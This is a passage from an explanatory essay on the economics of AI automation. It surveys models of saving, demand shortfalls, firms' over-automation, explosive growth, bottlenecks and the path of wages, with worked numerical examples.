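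Ghazanchyan, Goumilevski and Mourmouras (2024), in *Automation and Welfare*, add bequests to Sachs and Kotlikoff's model. Parents in the model leave money only if they care enough about their children, and these bequests can reduce or even reverse the harm from automation. The paper cites evidence that about half of households plan to leave an estate. The other half would pass on little, so bequests might keep the economy growing while many young people have only a falling wage.

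Automation could raise total saving. Trammell and Korinek point out that people who live mainly on wages currently save a smaller share of their income than people who live mainly on capital. If so, moving income from wages to capital should increase investment, contrary to what overlapping-generations models assume.

They also argue that saving could not fall fast enough to stop growth, at least under the usual assumptions about what people want. An investor who plans far ahead chooses a path on which

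growth of consumption = (return on capital − impatience) ÷ η

Here η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as a person gets richer. If impatience is 2 per cent a year and η is 2, consumption grows by 4 per cent a year when the return is 10 per cent, and by 14 per cent a year when the return is 30 per cent. As robots improve and returns rise, investors therefore plan for their consumption to grow faster and faster, which is possible only if they let their capital grow.

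This reasoning applies to families that treat their descendants' consumption as their own, so it does not rule out the decline in the first table. People there consume far more when old than when young, but each new generation starts again from a low wage.

The one exception for long-lived families is that growth need not keep accelerating if η rises quickly enough and without limit as people get richer. For this to happen, the rich would have to lose nearly all interest in consuming more.

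### Owners who have enough

Imas assumes that the owners of machines want only a limited amount of goods. In the example, 100 workers on an island catch fish and pick coconuts for 10 owners, each of whom wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. When machines take over both jobs, the workers have no income. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200, so most of the machines stand idle.

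Imas also gives a numerical version. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they earn, and owners spend 20 cents. Some spending, worth 38 at first, doesn't depend on income. When workers receive 60 per cent of income, people on average spend 62 cents of each extra dollar, and

output = 38 ÷ (1 − 0.62) = 100

AI then reduces the labour share to 5 per cent, so average spending drops to 23.5 cents of each extra dollar. Lower prices raise the fixed part of spending, but only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. Output is now 40 ÷ (1 − 0.235), or about 52, which is little more than half its earlier level even though the economy could produce more than ever.

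In these models, the owners of capital save too much and spend too little, whereas in the overlapping-generations models they save too little. The same owners can't do both at once, so combining the two kinds of model does not make a stronger case for decline.

The calculation also leaves out investment. Owners who do not spend their income on fish can spend it on machines, which gives machine makers customers. When Imas adds investment, output can stay at 100 only if investment rises from 15 to more than 50 per cent of output. Otherwise output falls to about 37, and the capital stock shrinks because firms do not replace idle machines.

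A surplus of savings normally lowers interest rates until firms borrow it. But interest rates can't fall far below zero, because savers can hold cash. If firms don't invest enough even at the lowest possible rate, a slump can last.

Imas considers investment on that scale unrealistic unless there are many more profitable opportunities. Full automation might provide them, because the profits that led firms to replace workers with machines would also be a reason to build more machines. In Hanson's fast-growing economy, investors want so many machines that interest rates soar. A slump would last only if machines were good enough to replace nearly everyone but building more of them was not worthwhile.

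A temporary slump is easier to imagine. Workers could lose their jobs within months, but power plants and chip factories take years to build. In the meantime, owners might hold cash or government bonds, and firms that sell to ordinary households would lose customers. Governments could respond as they do in other recessions, by giving people money to spend.

Imas does not expect AI to shrink the economy either. Automation will probably be more gradual than in the example, rich people keep finding new things to want, and governments are likely to act before output falls that far. But Imas thinks weak demand could still hold growth below the more optimistic forecasts.

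### Firms that ignore each other's lost customers

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) explain why firms might keep automating until they destroy their own market, even if every firm could foresee that outcome.

Suppose ten firms pay each worker 100, and AI can do a worker's job for 30, so replacing a worker saves 70. Workers spend half their income on what these firms sell, and those who lose their jobs get back only 30 per cent of their pay from new work or benefits. Each layoff therefore cuts the ten firms' combined sales by 35 (half of the worker's lost income of 70). But the firm that lays off the worker loses only a tenth of that, or 3.5, and its rivals lose the rest.

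Suppose also that each job is harder to automate than the last, with the extra cost rising by 1 for every additional percentage point of the workforce. Each firm then replaces 66.5 per cent of its workers, because each replacement up to that point saves the firm more than it loses. If the firms decided together, they would stop at 35 per cent. That would raise their profits by about 6 per original job, whereas replacing 66.5 per cent raises them by only about 1. With very many firms, the gain disappears entirely. A firm with no competitors would also stop at 35 per cent, because it would bear all the lost sales itself.

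Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six remedies. Retraining and giving workers shares in the firms reduce the problem without removing it. Voluntary bargaining among the firms fails because each would do better by breaking an agreement, whatever the others did. Neither a universal basic income nor a tax on capital income changes what a firm gains from one more layoff, though a basic income does help people live. Only a tax on automation solves the problem. Its rate per job equals the sales that other firms lose from each layoff, which is 31.5 in the example.

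Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show how competition can lead firms to automate more than is in their own interest, but their argument is not evidence that automation would shrink the economy. In their basic model, each firm produces the same amount whether people or machines do the work, so when demand falls, prices fall but output does not. The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their extra income on the industry's goods, and it does not track where that money goes instead. If owners spend it on data centres, another industry gains the sales that this one loses. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that firms still automate too much when wages can adjust and owners spend part of their income in the industry.

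### When people stop working

Output can also fall because people withdraw from work. Barkan (2024), in *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?*, models an economy in which one firm is the only seller of goods and the only employer. People will not work for less than a certain wage, called the reservation wage.

A firm maximizes what is left after paying its workers. Suppose people and machines together produce 100, and wages take 50. If machines alone can produce 60, dismissing everyone raises the firm's profit from 50 to 60, although output falls by 40 per cent. In Barkan's model, this happens soon after the productivity of automation passes a threshold. If automation keeps improving, output eventually exceeds its old level.

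The result can also occur in a competitive economy. An example is the earlier one with 100 people, 100 units of capital and robots that work on their own, if nobody will work for less than 0.5. The table shows what happens as each unit of robot capital produces more.

| Output per unit of robot capital | People working | Wage | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 100 | 0.67 | 100 |
| 0.59 | 100 | 0.50 | 109 |
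| 0.60 | 0 | none | 60 |
| 1.00 | 0 | none | 100 |
| 2.00 | 0 | none | 200 |

A slight improvement in robots nearly halves output, because it pushes the wage just below people's reservation wage, the lowest they will accept. The drop is sudden because everyone has the same reservation wage. If some people were willing to work for less than others, output would decline more gradually, or perhaps not at all.

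The fall in output also overstates the harm. People stop working because they value their free time at 0.5 or more, so they lose almost nothing when they leave. They suffered their main loss earlier, when the wage fell from 0.67 to 0.5. They can stop working only if they have something else to live on, such as benefits or help from relatives. People with no other income would have to accept any wage that kept them alive.

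Barkan's model holds the amount of capital fixed, which makes sense only if technology changes much faster than investors can build. In the table, the return on capital almost doubles between the first row and the third, so investors would have good reason to add more. About two thirds more capital would return output to 100, even if robots never improved again. The slump would therefore be temporary if owners saved. It could become permanent if all saving came from wages, as in the overlapping-generations models, because people without jobs would have no wages to save.

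### Does an economy need human buyers?

The software entrepreneur Martin Ford argued in *The Lights in the Tunnel* that full automation must eventually cause economic decline, because the people who lose their wages are also the ones who buy the products. Benzell and colleagues similarly write that smart machines "undermine their customer base".

In their model, however, firms sell everything they produce. The economy declines because people save too little to replace its capital, and giving customers more to spend would help only if they also saved more.

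Ford's argument also overlooks sales to investors. Every sale is income for somebody, as wages, profit, interest or rent, so total income is always enough to buy total output. If wages vanish from an economy that produces 100, owners receive the full 100. They might spend 5 on themselves and 95 on new machines. Shops and restaurants would close, while mines, chip factories and builders of power plants would expand. After that shift, output need not fall, and it could grow quickly because so much of it would be invested. In the extreme case in Korinek's model, machines produce only for other machines.

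Such an economy needs someone who wants more capital. Rich owners may keep accumulating it for power, status or their descendants, even when they have no use for more consumer goods. Companies may also keep reinvesting their profits because their managers want them to grow. If owners wanted neither more goods nor more machines, output would stop growing, as it does on Imas's island, where workers still want fish but have no money to buy it.

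Firms' need for customers therefore does little to protect people who live on wages. Grocers have reason to worry when workers lose their jobs, but companies that sell chips to data centres may not.

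## Explosive growth or bottlenecks: models of production and research

If owners keep reinvesting what their machines earn, output will grow, but economists disagree widely about how fast. Many expect AI to add about a percentage point to yearly growth. Others take seriously the possibility of explosive growth, which Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) defines as world output rising by more than 30 per cent a year. At that rate, about ten times the recent one, the economy would double in less than three years. The speed of growth matters for wages because some of the things that could slow it would also keep human labour valuable.

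### Machines that build machines

Suppose machines can do all production work and land is plentiful. Output is then A × capital, where A is what a unit of capital produces in a year. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, show that in such an economy

growth = growth of A + saving rate × A − wear

With A at 0.4, for example, 100 units of capital produce 40 units of output. If people save a fifth of that, they invest 8 units. Five of these replace worn-out capital, so the capital stock grows by 3 per cent. If A also rises by 2 per cent a year, output grows by 5 per cent.

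After 35 years A has doubled and growth is 13 per cent. After another 35 years growth is 29 per cent. A one-off improvement in technology raises growth permanently here because each machine needs less time to produce another one. In the Solow model, the same improvement raises income but leaves long-run growth unchanged.

Trammell and Korinek find that automating production is enough to raise growth across a wide range of models. How soon growth becomes explosive depends on assumptions such as the saving rate. In this example, it takes about 70 years if people save a fifth of output, but if they saved half, growth would be 17 per cent from the start.

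### The idea equation

So far A has improved by itself. In reality somebody has to do the research, and economists usually describe the process with an idea equation:

new ideas per year = research effort × (existing ideas)^φ

The exponent φ (phi) measures how past discoveries affect later ones. It is positive if they help, as the microscope helped biologists, and negative if researchers find the easy ideas first and leave the hard ones. If A stands for the stock of ideas, dividing both sides by A gives

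growth of technology = research effort ÷ A^(1 − φ)

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) sets φ at −2, following earlier estimates of how much harder ideas have become to find. The exponent 1 − φ is then 3, so in steady growth technology improves a third as fast as research effort grows, as in the earlier example from Restrepo's model.

When machines do research, better technology leads to more output, which pays for more machines, which do more research. Aghion and colleagues work out when this loop makes growth accelerate. Suppose

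output = A × capital^α × people^(1 − α)

research effort = capital^β × people^(1 − β)

where α and β are the fractions of production and research that machines do. If both are 80 per cent, a 1 per cent improvement in technology eventually leads to 5 per cent more capital, since the extra output pays for investment that produces still more output. That much capital adds 4 per cent to research effort, which in turn improves technology by a third as much, or 1.33 per cent. The improvement has produced one larger than itself, so growth keeps accelerating. In general this happens if

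1/(1 − α) × β/(1 − φ) > 1

The table keeps φ at −2.

| Production done by machines | Research done by machines | Further improvement from a 1% improvement | Does growth keep accelerating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | None | 0 | No |
| One third | All | 0.50% | No |
| 70% | 70% | 0.78% | No |
| 80% | 80% | 1.33% | Yes |
| 90% | 50% | 1.67% | Yes |

At 70 per cent, each round of improvement is smaller than the last. Together the rounds still improve technology by 4.5 per cent, so automation helps a great deal without causing an explosion. Automating research alone does not cause an explosion either, because a third of production is too little to turn new ideas into many more machines. If φ were one half instead of −2, fully automated research would cause an explosion by itself.

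Above the threshold, output becomes infinite in finite time, as it does in Farboodi and colleagues' model. So something outside the model, such as an energy shortage, would have to stop the acceleration.

### A shrinking population

The same equation implies that, in an economy that relies on human researchers, long-run growth depends on growth in the number of people looking for ideas. Jones makes this argument in *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, and worries about what will happen when populations decline. Jones had already examined that question in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022).

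Suppose technology now improves by 1 per cent a year, φ is −2, and the number of researchers falls by 1 per cent a year. Technology would never become more than 59 per cent better than it is today. If the number of researchers stayed constant, technology would reach that level in a century and keep improving, but more and more slowly.

Malthus thought a smaller population would be richer because each person would have more land. Jones argues that a shrinking population eventually stops getting richer because it runs out of people to invent things. Both could be true, with a one-off gain from extra land followed by stagnation. Machine researchers would prevent that stagnation. If their number grew by 10 per cent a year, technology would improve by about 3.3 per cent a year regardless of the birth rate.

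### When nine tenths of the work is free

The table of thresholds assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly one between tasks. Aghion and colleagues think it is more likely to be below one, which would make tasks gross complements. An economy with unlimited software but no electricians can't wire its buildings by using more software. If tasks are complements, automating 80 or even 99 per cent of the work does not make growth explode, because the remaining tasks limit total output.

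They link this to an observation the economist William Baumol made in 1967. Industries whose productivity grows quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy because their products become cheap. Spending shifts to industries that improve slowly, and these then determine how fast the whole economy can grow.

Imagine an economy of 100 people and ten essential tasks. Ten people work on each task and each person produces one unit of it. The elasticity of substitution is one half, which gives

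output = 100 ÷ (sum of 1/amount of each task)

Each of the ten tasks contributes 1/10 to the sum, so output is 100. Suppose machines now make nine of the tasks free, in unlimited amounts. Those nine terms drop to zero, the sum falls to 1/10, and output rises only tenfold, to 1,000.

Jones and Tonetti give a general formula for this. If tasks that account for a share s of costs become free and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

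(1/(1 − s))^(elasticity/(1 − elasticity))

| Elasticity of substitution | 2% of costs become free | 90% become free | 99% become free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 times | 2.7 times | 7.2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy, so making it free would add roughly 2 per cent or less to output unless the elasticity is fairly high. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive work at a third of GDP and calculate that infinitely productive machines for all of it would raise output by 18 per cent if the elasticity is 0.3. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) cites an essay by Jones in which replacing half of all inputs raises output by 19 per cent. By the formula above, that would require an elasticity of about 0.2.

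"Nothing else changes" is a strong assumption, since it leaves the people who did the free tasks idle. If all 90 of them moved to the tenth task in the example, output would rise another tenfold, to 10,000. With an elasticity of 0.3, the total gain would be 27-fold instead of 2.7-fold.

Even if bottlenecks limit the total gain in output, growth can be fast while that gain is happening. A tenfold rise in output over 50 years means growth of less than 5 per cent a year, but over ten years it means 26 per cent. Bottlenecks therefore make growth slow only if automation is gradual or people can't move to the work that remains.

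### How long the last tasks take

History suggests that automation is usually gradual. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, engines and computers. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. Perhaps each great invention kept growth from slowing, and AI will be the next to do so. Self-driving cars show how long the last steps of automation can take. In slides from May 2026, Jones notes that more than 20 years have passed since DARPA, the American defence research agency, held its 2005 race for driverless cars.

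Jones and Tonetti try to measure how quickly such bottlenecks disappear. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in several industries and estimate how far machines had taken over each in different years. For American private business, they put the automated share at a third in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. They calculate that if machines had taken over no further tasks after 1950, at least 87 per cent of later productivity growth would have been lost. Faster machines alone would have raised productivity little, because people would still have been doing the slow tasks.

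ChatGPT's judgement is a weak basis for these figures. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each does. When they assume automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the gap shrinks to 0.1 points.

They then simulate two futures in which machines do both research and production. If automation continues as it has in private business, average income in 2060 is only 13 per cent higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth is much faster. Jones's slides, which use updated numbers, show it reaching 7 per cent by 2030 and 13 per cent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless there are essential tasks that machines can never do.

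The two futures differ mainly in the strength of the research loop. In the first, a 1 per cent improvement in technology eventually leads to a further improvement of 0.95 per cent, and in the second, to one of 2.06 per cent. Even 0.95 is close enough to one to matter a great deal in the very long run:

long-run growth of income per person = 0.95/(1 − 0.95) × population growth

Jones and Tonetti assume that population grows by 1 per cent a year, which implies that economic growth eventually reaches 19 per cent a year, though only after centuries. If population grew by 0.1 per cent a year, economic growth would eventually be only 1.9 per cent, and with a constant population it would fall to zero. Population decline therefore remains a threat to growth even when machines do most of the research, as long as the feedback loop is too weak to sustain growth by itself.

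Critics mostly dispute the assumptions about timing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, rather than 13 per cent, on the grounds that automation will come sooner than Jones assumes. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement between economists and AI researchers largely to how seriously economists take bottlenecks. Past automation is a reasonable guide to machines that take over one task at a time, but much less so to machines that can learn any task, because the economy has never had them.

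### Research on AI itself

Software might improve much faster than technology in general. An AI system that writes better AI software in effect adds researchers the next day, without waiting for a factory to build anything.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy with several kinds of research. Growth becomes explosive if two feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In the technological loop, progress in one field makes research in others more productive. In the economic loop, higher output funds more research.

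Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in software leads directly to a further 0.8 per cent improvement, because better AI does better software research. That feedback alone would die out. But if the first improvement also raises output and pays for research that improves software by another 0.3 per cent, the total is 1.1 per cent and growth accelerates. A small amount of automation elsewhere in the economy can therefore be enough to make growth accelerate.

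In a simple simulation based on recent AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research, along with 5 per cent of research in other fields, produces infinite growth within six years. They also find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if task automation advances quickly enough. Much of the argument depends on this condition, which is not met in Jones and Tonetti's slower future.

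Better software might also run into physical limits. Aghion and colleagues compare computing, which became about 10¹¹ times faster between the Second World War and 2016, with power plants, whose efficiency has improved only modestly and can't rise much further because of the laws of thermodynamics. Even an AI system that was brilliant at designing power plants could find little to improve.

Human scientists need ever more years of study to reach the frontier of their fields, but an AI system could learn far more of what is already known than a person can. Some of the past decline in research productivity may therefore come from the limits of human researchers, which would make φ = −2 too pessimistic for AI.

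### The case for explosive growth and its sceptics

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who later helped to found Mechanize, reviewed the debate in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They give three reasons why growth might become about ten times faster. First, if investors can expand the workforce, the increasing returns from having more inventors come back. Second, that workforce could grow very quickly. Third, automating many tasks within a few years would bring a large one-off gain, as in the tenfold example above.

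They consider nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks, slow automation and the difficulty of making AI systems do what people want. They think most of these are unlikely to be decisive. For example, a regulation that raises costs by a quarter would hardly matter to an economy that doubles every three years, though a ban on building data centres might. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible once AI can broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. Their main uncertainties are how strictly governments will regulate, how severe physical bottlenecks will be, how fast automation will happen and how much superhuman abilities are worth.

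Derick Almeida, Wim Naudé and Tiago Sequeira are more sceptical in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (2024). They model three ways AI might help research: by making researchers more productive, by adding to their effective number, and by making innovation easier in general. In simulations based on American data, growth explodes only under specific and perhaps unlikely combinations of assumptions, so they do not consider an explosion imminent.

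These conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Almeida and colleagues examine AI's effect on the production of ideas, while Erdil and Besiroglu examine what would happen if machines could replace labour throughout the economy. In the table of thresholds, automating all research leaves growth below the threshold when people still do most of the production, while automating both research and production takes growth well above it.

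Aghion and colleagues argue that very rapid invention could itself slow or even end growth. If AI produces inventions so quickly that each becomes obsolete almost at once, nobody can profit from them for long. If one step of the process still needs human researchers, firms would then stop paying for that step. Governments could fund the research instead, and the problem disappears if machines do every step.

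Most economists seem to side with the sceptics. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a survey in which economists and AI experts predicted that, with extremely rapid AI progress by 2030, the American economy would grow by 3.5 per cent a year by 2050, compared with 2.4 per cent in 2025. Only about 5 per cent of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement about what AI would be able to do, so the rest must come largely from disagreement about how the economy would respond. But extremely rapid progress may fall short of full automation, so the survey does not show what these experts would expect if machines could do everything.

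### Who earns more when growth is slow?

The ten-task economy also shows how bottlenecks affect pay. At first everyone earns 1. When machines make nine tasks free, the ten people who do the tenth task earn 100 each, and the other 90 earn nothing. If all 100 people can do the tenth task, everyone earns 100. Capital is so plentiful that it earns nothing, and workers receive all of a much larger output.

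Something similar can happen within a job. Jones observes that radiologists have become more numerous and better paid even though machines can read scans, because radiologists also do many other tasks. Automating three quarters of a job's tasks can raise its pay, but automating all of them, as with taxi driving, lowers it.

Restrepo's model of bottleneck work implies that high pay for the last human tasks also gives firms a strong reason to automate them. In the earlier example of planning and repairs, automating repairs removed the bottleneck and output jumped, but the wage fell by two thirds.

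Fast growth and high wages can still go together for a long time. Aghion and colleagues describe an economy that grows steadily as machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. People's share of tasks shrinks towards zero, but they keep about two thirds of all income because their work remains essential. In Jones and Tonetti's faster scenario, growth explodes while workers keep more than 60 per cent of income, provided some task, however small, is always left for them. If machines take over the last task as well, workers' share of income falls to zero.

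Slow growth, however, does not guarantee good wages. Suppose the tenth task is supplying energy, machines can do everything else, and the energy supply is fixed at 10 units. Output is 1,000, the same as when ten people did the tenth task, but all of it goes to the owners of energy and the wage is zero. A bottleneck protects workers only if the scarce input is their labour. Conversable Economist lists land, natural resources and slow political and organisational change among the things that will hold growth back. Under full automation, none of these would by itself create demand for human labour.

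### Can technology outrun a growing machine population?

Machine workers could multiply much faster than people, but they could also do research, so technology might stay ahead of them.

If φ is −2 and research effort grows in step with the machine workforce, technology improves a third as fast as the workforce grows. So when workers and equipment increase a thousandfold, technology becomes ten times better. The table combines this with the two earlier examples of fixed land, in which land starts with 5 per cent of income. It assumes that machines are perfect substitutes for people and that better technology raises the productivity of both equally.

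| Workers and equipment | Technology | Wage if land's share stays at 5% | Wage if land is hard to replace (elasticity 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 2.2 | 192% | 103% |
| 100 | 4.6 | 369% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 708% | 0.4% |

In the third column, technology raises wages faster than crowding lowers them, indefinitely. Crowding lowers wage growth by 5 per cent of the workforce's growth rate, while research raises it by 33 per cent of that rate. Wages would rise even if land's share were 30 per cent, as long as it stayed constant.

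In the last column, technology keeps up only until the workforce and its equipment have grown about tenfold. That would take 17 years if they doubled every five years, and little more than three if they doubled every year. Faster growth therefore makes wages fall sooner in this case.

Energy sets a limit even in the favourable case. If energy use grew by 30 per cent a year along with output, Nachtrieb and Smith's comparison implies that after about 30 years it would match all the sunlight the Earth intercepts. If the machine workforce then stopped growing, technological improvement would slow from 10 per cent a year to 2.5 per cent within a decade and 1 per cent within three decades.

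The number of machines could grow further only if each used less energy. But that would make machine workers cheaper without making people more productive, which would push wages down.

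## Calibrated simulations of wages on the way to full automation

Someone who is 30 when machines begin to take over most work will care more about wages over the next few decades than about where they eventually settle. Economists study those decades by calibrating a model, choosing its numbers so that it reproduces facts such as today's labour share, and then running it forward year by year.

### A race between automation and investment

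*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by complexity, meaning how much computing a machine needs to do them. In its model, artificial general intelligence (AGI) amounts to full automation. People can do any task, while machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, which rises over time. Where both can do a task, one unit of capital does as much as one worker.

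At the start, machines can do 61 per cent of tasks, and there are 4.6 units of capital per worker. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so the tasks that only people can do are bottlenecks. With these numbers the wage is 1.40 and workers receive 66 per cent of income.

When machines take over another task, output rises because capital is more plentiful than labour, and the remaining human work becomes more valuable. But the people who did that task move into the remaining ones, which lowers pay. The table applies Korinek and Suh's wage formula to three amounts of capital per worker.

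| Tasks machines can do | Wage with 4.6 units of capital | Wage with 9.2 units | Wage with 46 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 1.40 | 2.05 | 2.94 |
| 70% | 1.17 | 2.19 | 4.44 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 1.67 | 6.88 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.52 | 6.56 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If capital never grew, further automation would lower wages from the start. With ten times as much capital, wages would keep rising until machines could do about 85 per cent of tasks.

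Wages can reach their minimum of 0.50 well before full automation. With 4.6 units of capital per worker, they do so when only 18 per cent of tasks still require people. Those tasks are too few to occupy everyone, so some people do the same tasks as machines and earn what a unit of capital earns.

The outcome therefore depends on whether investment keeps up with automation. In this calibration, capital can grow by 18 per cent a year in the long run. If machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, wages grow by 2 per cent a year. Wage growth rises with faster automation until it peaks at 18 per cent, when machines take over 9 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. At an automation rate of 14 per cent, wage growth is down to 8 per cent. If the automation rate exceeds 18 per cent, wages fall to 0.50 and stay there.

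### Four scenarios and their dates

In Korinek and Suh's "business as usual" scenario, machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Output and wages both grow by about 2 per cent a year, much as they have in rich countries over the past century.

Two further scenarios use the timing suggested by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who estimated in May 2023 that AGI was 5 to 20 years away. If full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before machines can do everything. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. Counting from the paper's publication in March 2024, wages would collapse in 2027 and full automation would arrive in 2029 in the faster scenario. In the slower one, full automation would arrive in 2044. Output eventually grows by 18 per cent a year in both scenarios, but the wage stays at 0.50, little more than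 a third of its starting level.

In the fourth scenario, machines quickly take over many tasks and then progress slowly through the rest. Wages collapse as in the five-year scenario but begin to recover around year nine. By then there is enough capital to make human labour scarce again.

A shortage of computers could also make wages fall and then recover. Suppose computers suddenly become able to do many tasks, but firms have to build enough of them first. People keep doing those tasks until then, and their wages fall as more computers come into use. Once computers do all of that work, adding more raises wages, because people do only work that complements them.

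These simulations leave out land and other fixed factors. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed factor that receives 10 per cent of income, wages eventually fall even in the business-as-usual scenario. They peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years a worker earns no more than a unit of capital. Growth eventually stops, with the wage at 0.14. This equals the yearly cost of a unit of capital that could replace the worker, made up of 4 per cent interest and 10 per cent wear.

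General technology doesn't improve in that run. In another run, machines also do research and there is no fixed factor. Wages then grow faster and faster, and output becomes infinite shortly after year ten. Korinek and Suh expect both forces to matter but do not simulate them together.

They also consider a government that can hold automation back and wants wages to grow as fast as possible. In the 20-year scenario, it would start holding automation back in year 14. Wages would then keep growing instead of collapsing. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would give up almost all of what it could have produced.

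### How far would wages fall?

Trammell objects that the level wages collapse to is arbitrary. An ordinary production function with capital and labour has an elasticity of substitution and a share parameter, which sets the weight on each input. Economists can choose both to match today's economy. To represent full automation, they raise the elasticity until capital and labour are perfect substitutes, but they also have to decide what happens to the share parameter.

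According to Trammell, Korinek and Suh keep the share parameter fixed but could equally have let it rise with substitutability, and wages would then have settled at a different level. Trammell reports that Korinek agreed in discussion that the choice had no particular justification.

The task model has a similar weakness, because it assumes that one unit of capital will do as much as one worker in every task. Current data can't test this assumption for the 39 per cent of tasks that only people can do today. If a unit of capital could do only a tenth of a person's work in those tasks, the model would fit today's economy just as well, but under full automation the wage would settle at about 1.46, slightly above its starting level. Growth would be about 0.3 per cent a year instead of 18 per cent. If a unit of capital could do twice a person's work in those tasks, people would move to the other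 tasks, where they can still match a unit of capital, and the wage would settle at about 0.64.

The simulated collapse is therefore weak evidence that wages would fall by two thirds, or even fall at all. The conclusion that wages stop rising after full automation, unless technology improves, does not depend on this choice.

### Recoveries that take generations

Berg and colleagues model robots as a separate kind of capital, which replaces people but needs buildings and other equipment. They start from an economy like that of the United States, in which wages make up 61 per cent of income, returns on robots 4 per cent and returns on other capital 35 per cent. Only the owners of capital save. Robots then become more productive, and nine tenths of the improvement comes within 15 years.

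In the scenario where wages stay below their old level for 20 years and end up 24 per cent higher, the recovery comes from investment in ordinary capital. More robot labour makes buildings and equipment more profitable, so owners build more until the return falls back to the level they require. Firms then pay the same as before for ordinary capital but less for robot labour. Competition passes this saving on to human workers, whose labour is the one input that investors can't multiply. When Berg and colleagues hold ordinary capital fixed, the wage ends up 11 per cent lower instead of 24 per cent higher, and output rises by 21 per cent instead of 71 per cent.

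Workers do worse in a second version of the model, where robots can't do some tasks. About half of workers do these tasks at the start, and people can switch freely between the two kinds of work. With the same elasticity of 2.5 between robots and people and the same threefold rise in robot productivity, wages take 27 years to recover instead of 20 and end up 20 per cent higher instead of 24. This is because displaced workers crowd into the protected tasks, and the smaller gain from robots leads to less investment.

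The elasticity has a large effect on how long wages take to recover. At 2.5, wages in this second version fall by at most 5 per cent. At 5, they fall by 21 per cent and take 38 years to recover, but eventually rise 71 per cent above their old level. At 10, improving robots by only 50 per cent keeps wages below their old level for 142 years. At 20, a 20 per cent improvement leaves them still about 1 per cent below that level after 283 years.

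Other assumptions matter less. Berg and colleagues vary how quickly owners can add capital, how willing they are to postpone consumption and how well ordinary capital replaces labour. With robot elasticities of 2.5 and 5, the period of low wages lasts between 12 and 51 years in nearly all of these runs, and in one run wages do not fall at all.

Governments could compensate workers, because output is higher throughout. In the 20-year scenario, keeping workers' incomes from falling takes about a third of the capital owners' extra income on average, and never more than 2.7 per cent of GDP. But these simulations include only one wave of progress. If robots kept improving, further waves could arrive before wages had recovered from the first.

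### Higher wages but a smaller share of income

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) gives a more favourable picture. Its model combines physical capital, which earns a third of income, with labour and AI capital, which have an elasticity of substitution of 2. If AI capital grows by 10 per cent while hours and physical capital stay the same, output rises by 1.38 per cent and the wage by 0.35 per cent. The labour share falls by 1.03 per cent because wages rise more slowly than output.

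Yango separates the effect on wages into two parts. Higher output per worker would by itself raise the wage by 1.38 per cent, but AI's replacement of labour offsets 1.03 percentage points of that gain. The second effect grows with the elasticity and exceeds the first when the elasticity is above about 3, the same threshold as in Edhan and Hellman's model. When the elasticity is between 1 and 3, the wage rises while the labour share falls.

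The gap becomes much larger if AI capital keeps growing. By Yango's formula, a thousandfold increase would nearly double the wage but cut the labour share from 53 to 7 per cent. With an elasticity of 5 and the same starting share for AI, the wage would fall by almost half.

Yango considers elasticities above 3 implausible, but bases this on estimates for capital in general, and most capital cannot do a person's job. Berg and colleagues found no direct estimates for robots, but they cite a calibration in which the elasticity for computing equipment has risen from 2.5 to 3.3 since the late 1990s, which would already have crossed the threshold. Yango's simulations cover small, temporary improvements in AI, so they are a better guide to partial automation than to an economy in which machines can do everything.

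Saving also affects wages in this model. An equally small shock to life expectancy eventually raises wages about five times as much as the AI shock does, because people save more for retirement and the extra capital makes workers more productive.

### Investment that pays for its own automation

Korinek and Suh assume the speed of automation in their scenarios, but in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) it depends on how much the world invests. Part of each year's output pays for chips, data centres and research into better hardware and algorithms. Some of the resulting computing power trains larger AI models, which can do more kinds of task, and the rest runs "digital workers" that do those tasks. Output grows, so there is more to invest the following year.

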